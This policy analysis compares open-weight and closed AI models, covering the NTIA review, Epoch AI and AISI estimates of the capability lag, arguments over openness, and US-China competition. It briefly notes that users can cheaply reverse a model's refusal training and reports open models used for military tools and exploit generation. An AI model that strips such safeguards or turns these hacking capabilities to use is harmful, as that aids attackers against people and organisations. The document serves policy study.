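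NTIA based its findings largely on 332 public comments, two public events and discussions with experts. Its executive summary, which lists its recommendations, does not cite a share of open releases. Epoch AI's figure would have been weak evidence because its notable models include weather-forecasting models and geometry solvers, which are outside the scope of NTIA's review.

The review centred on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other technologies. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, publishing a model's weights adds little risk. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to monitor them and prepare to act. Supporters of openness welcomed the report. *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open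 Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), from the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, praised its attention to competition, research and American interests abroad.

NTIA acknowledged that waiting for evidence could mean learning that a model is dangerous only after its developer has released it. Closed models can give an earlier warning if they reach dangerous capabilities first. NTIA therefore recommended that the government measure how long open models take to match closed ones.

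### Epoch AI's estimate of a one-year lag

Epoch AI published an estimate of that lag in November 2024. Its researchers compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. TIME quoted the lead researcher, Ben Cottier, as saying that the best open model matched closed models "with a lag of about one year". Llama 3.1-405B, for instance, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

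The one-year estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones summarizes results that varied widely by task. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, gives Epoch AI's range as 5 to 22 months. TIME's article discusses the lag but does not mention the share of notable models that were open.

Epoch AI's researchers saw the lag between closed and open models as time for policymakers and developers to assess new capabilities before open models had them. Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos, told TIME that if the gap widens, dangerous capabilities will appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If it narrows, she said, governments have to think much harder about whether, how and when to regulate open models, which have no central developer for regulators to deal with.

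The estimate supports the idea of a warning period, although a year may be too short to pass a law. A narrow gap between open and closed models is dangerous only if the leading closed models are dangerous, so the lag needs to be read together with tests of what those models can do.

### Why later estimates range from two months to ten

Epoch AI's later estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal analysis from June 2026, uses a similar index from Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models*, which the team behind the WeirdML benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, compares results on 17 separate benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures only hacking skills.

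| Source | Models or period covered | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Recent models, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 2 to 3.5 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Recent models, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
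| *How far behind are open models* | Recent models, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the spread depends on what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the results. In its 2026 analysis, an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 153.5, but their uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so Kimi K2.6 may count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

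The apparent increase from about three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The earlier average had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the new figure, and Epoch AI changed its calculation between the two estimates.

The measured gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Llama 3.1-405B matched GPT-4 after about 16 months, but Epoch AI later rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only a month older. The LessWrong analysis includes more of the gaps with older closed models. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each threshold. An open model that passes several thresholds at once can contribute both short and long gaps.

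The most important difference for policy is between public and private benchmarks. Developers can train a model on public test questions, by accident or to raise its score, but private questions are harder to obtain. Open models lagged behind closed ones by almost twice as long on private benchmarks, which suggests that public scores overstate how well open models perform. The LessWrong team suspects that the gap on real work is even larger, because big developers of closed models learn from more business customers, though it calls this speculation.

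The private figure may be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, which may have helped its closed models. Even so, 8 to 10 months is probably a better guide to general ability than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models.

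The two analyses from outside Epoch AI also appear to conflict on the trend. In the personal analysis, the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has shrunk since. The LessWrong team found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 just a month later, in January 2025, and has grown since. DeepSeek-R1 was the company's first major reasoning model, and it passed several thresholds about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, so a trend that starts with R1 begins from an unusually small gap.

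General indexes can also hide differences between skills. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer attacks it was closer to Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests and a newer model, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

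Open-weight models can trail closed ones by only a short time and still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Only two months before GLM-5.2's release, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured.

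### The arguments for and against open weights

Supporters argue that openness lets outsiders find a model's faults. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told TIME that any model that becomes basic infrastructure for society needs an open version. He gave the example of Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator whose training data critics could search for bias and copyright infringement. They could do this only because the data was public, and most open-weight developers keep theirs private. The stronger argument is that some safety research, including part of AISI's work, needs the weights themselves.

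Open weights also create competition. A customer can keep using a downloaded model even if its developer raises prices or discontinues it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one marketplace in which open and closed models gained or lost market share as their relative prices and capabilities changed, which suggests that they compete for the same customers. The price difference can be very large, and low prices benefit attackers as well as customers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less capable.

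Some supporters see open models as a source of national influence. In November 2024, Meta made Llama available to American defence and security agencies, arguing that US leadership in open AI mattered for the economy and global security.

Advocates often back these arguments with counts of public projects. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Stanford HAI's 2026 figures of more than five million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and over two million models on Hugging Face. *Beyond the Binary* cites GitHub's count of almost 150,000 generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than in 2023. These counts show a lot of activity, but they don't include closed models, so they can't show a shift from closed to open.

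Those who favour limits on open-weight releases point out that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that copies can survive elsewhere even if the developer removes the original. A company that sells API access can block a criminal's account or fix a safeguard for every user at once, but a developer can do neither for downloaded copies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because users can reverse that training cheaply.

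Open-weight models have already been misused. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese research institutions linked to the army had built a military tool from an old version of Llama, although Meta's licence banned military use. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. These are serious reasons to test models before release, at least for hacking skills.

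Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can be reused against millions. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. This objection is strong for organisations that are slow to install fixes, but weaker for companies with good security teams, which can use the same models to find their own flaws first.

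The open-weight share would not settle the policy arguments about misuse or competition. One sufficiently dangerous open model is enough for misuse, whether 10% or 60% of that year's models are open. Competition also depends more on whether a few open models are good and cheap than on how many there are.

### Rivalry with China

By 2025, American officials were more concerned with which country's open models the world would use than with whether models should be open. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left release decisions to developers but called for federal support for open models. The plan argued that the United States needed leading open models because such models could become global standards in business and research. Its passage on open models cites no release share, lag or download count.

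In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, relied on measures of adoption. It reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest ecosystem on Hugging Face, and argued that wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models, which attracts more users. According to Reuters' *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* (2026), the commission concluded that this advantage lets China challenge American companies despite its limited access to advanced chips. Download figures support the claim of wide use, but they do not show that this use improves later models.

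The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* cited estimates that around 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models. The meaning of this figure depends on which start-ups were counted. If it covered only those that build on open models, and they made up a quarter of all start-ups, then 20% of all start-ups would be using Chinese open models.

Other witnesses and analysts cited the lag between countries, which differs from the lag between open and closed models because it includes closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max. In April 2026, Mahmood told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese AI was generally considered about seven months behind American AI, and attributed much of its progress to theft. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that policymakers should also ask what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms. This is the better question for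 security, because a model that can hack a bank is dangerous however far it trails the leading model.

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, used both measures in a joint report on 20 November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They wrote that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main evidence was that an American developer had found Z.ai's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Five months before that finding, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

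A lag of five months is hardly different from one of six, and in October Epoch AI had put the lag in hacking skills at 6 to 7 months. The evidence about absolute ability is more worrying, because anyone could now download a model with a skill that had kept a closed model off the market. The committees also described a series of breaches at South Korean financial institutions in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

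The committees' evidence on American use of Chinese models is narrower. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Three companies chosen for investigation can illustrate why businesses adopt the models, but they can't be used to estimate how many do. The committees found that much of the use is hard to track, which supports their proposal for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

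They also recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that the investigation considered whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

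The committees' claim that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model is about price and performance, so counting American releases could not test it. Epoch AI's capability scores are a better test. In the May 2026 data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. That 10.8-point difference is larger than the average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models, though gpt-oss-120b was eight months older than Kimi K2.6.
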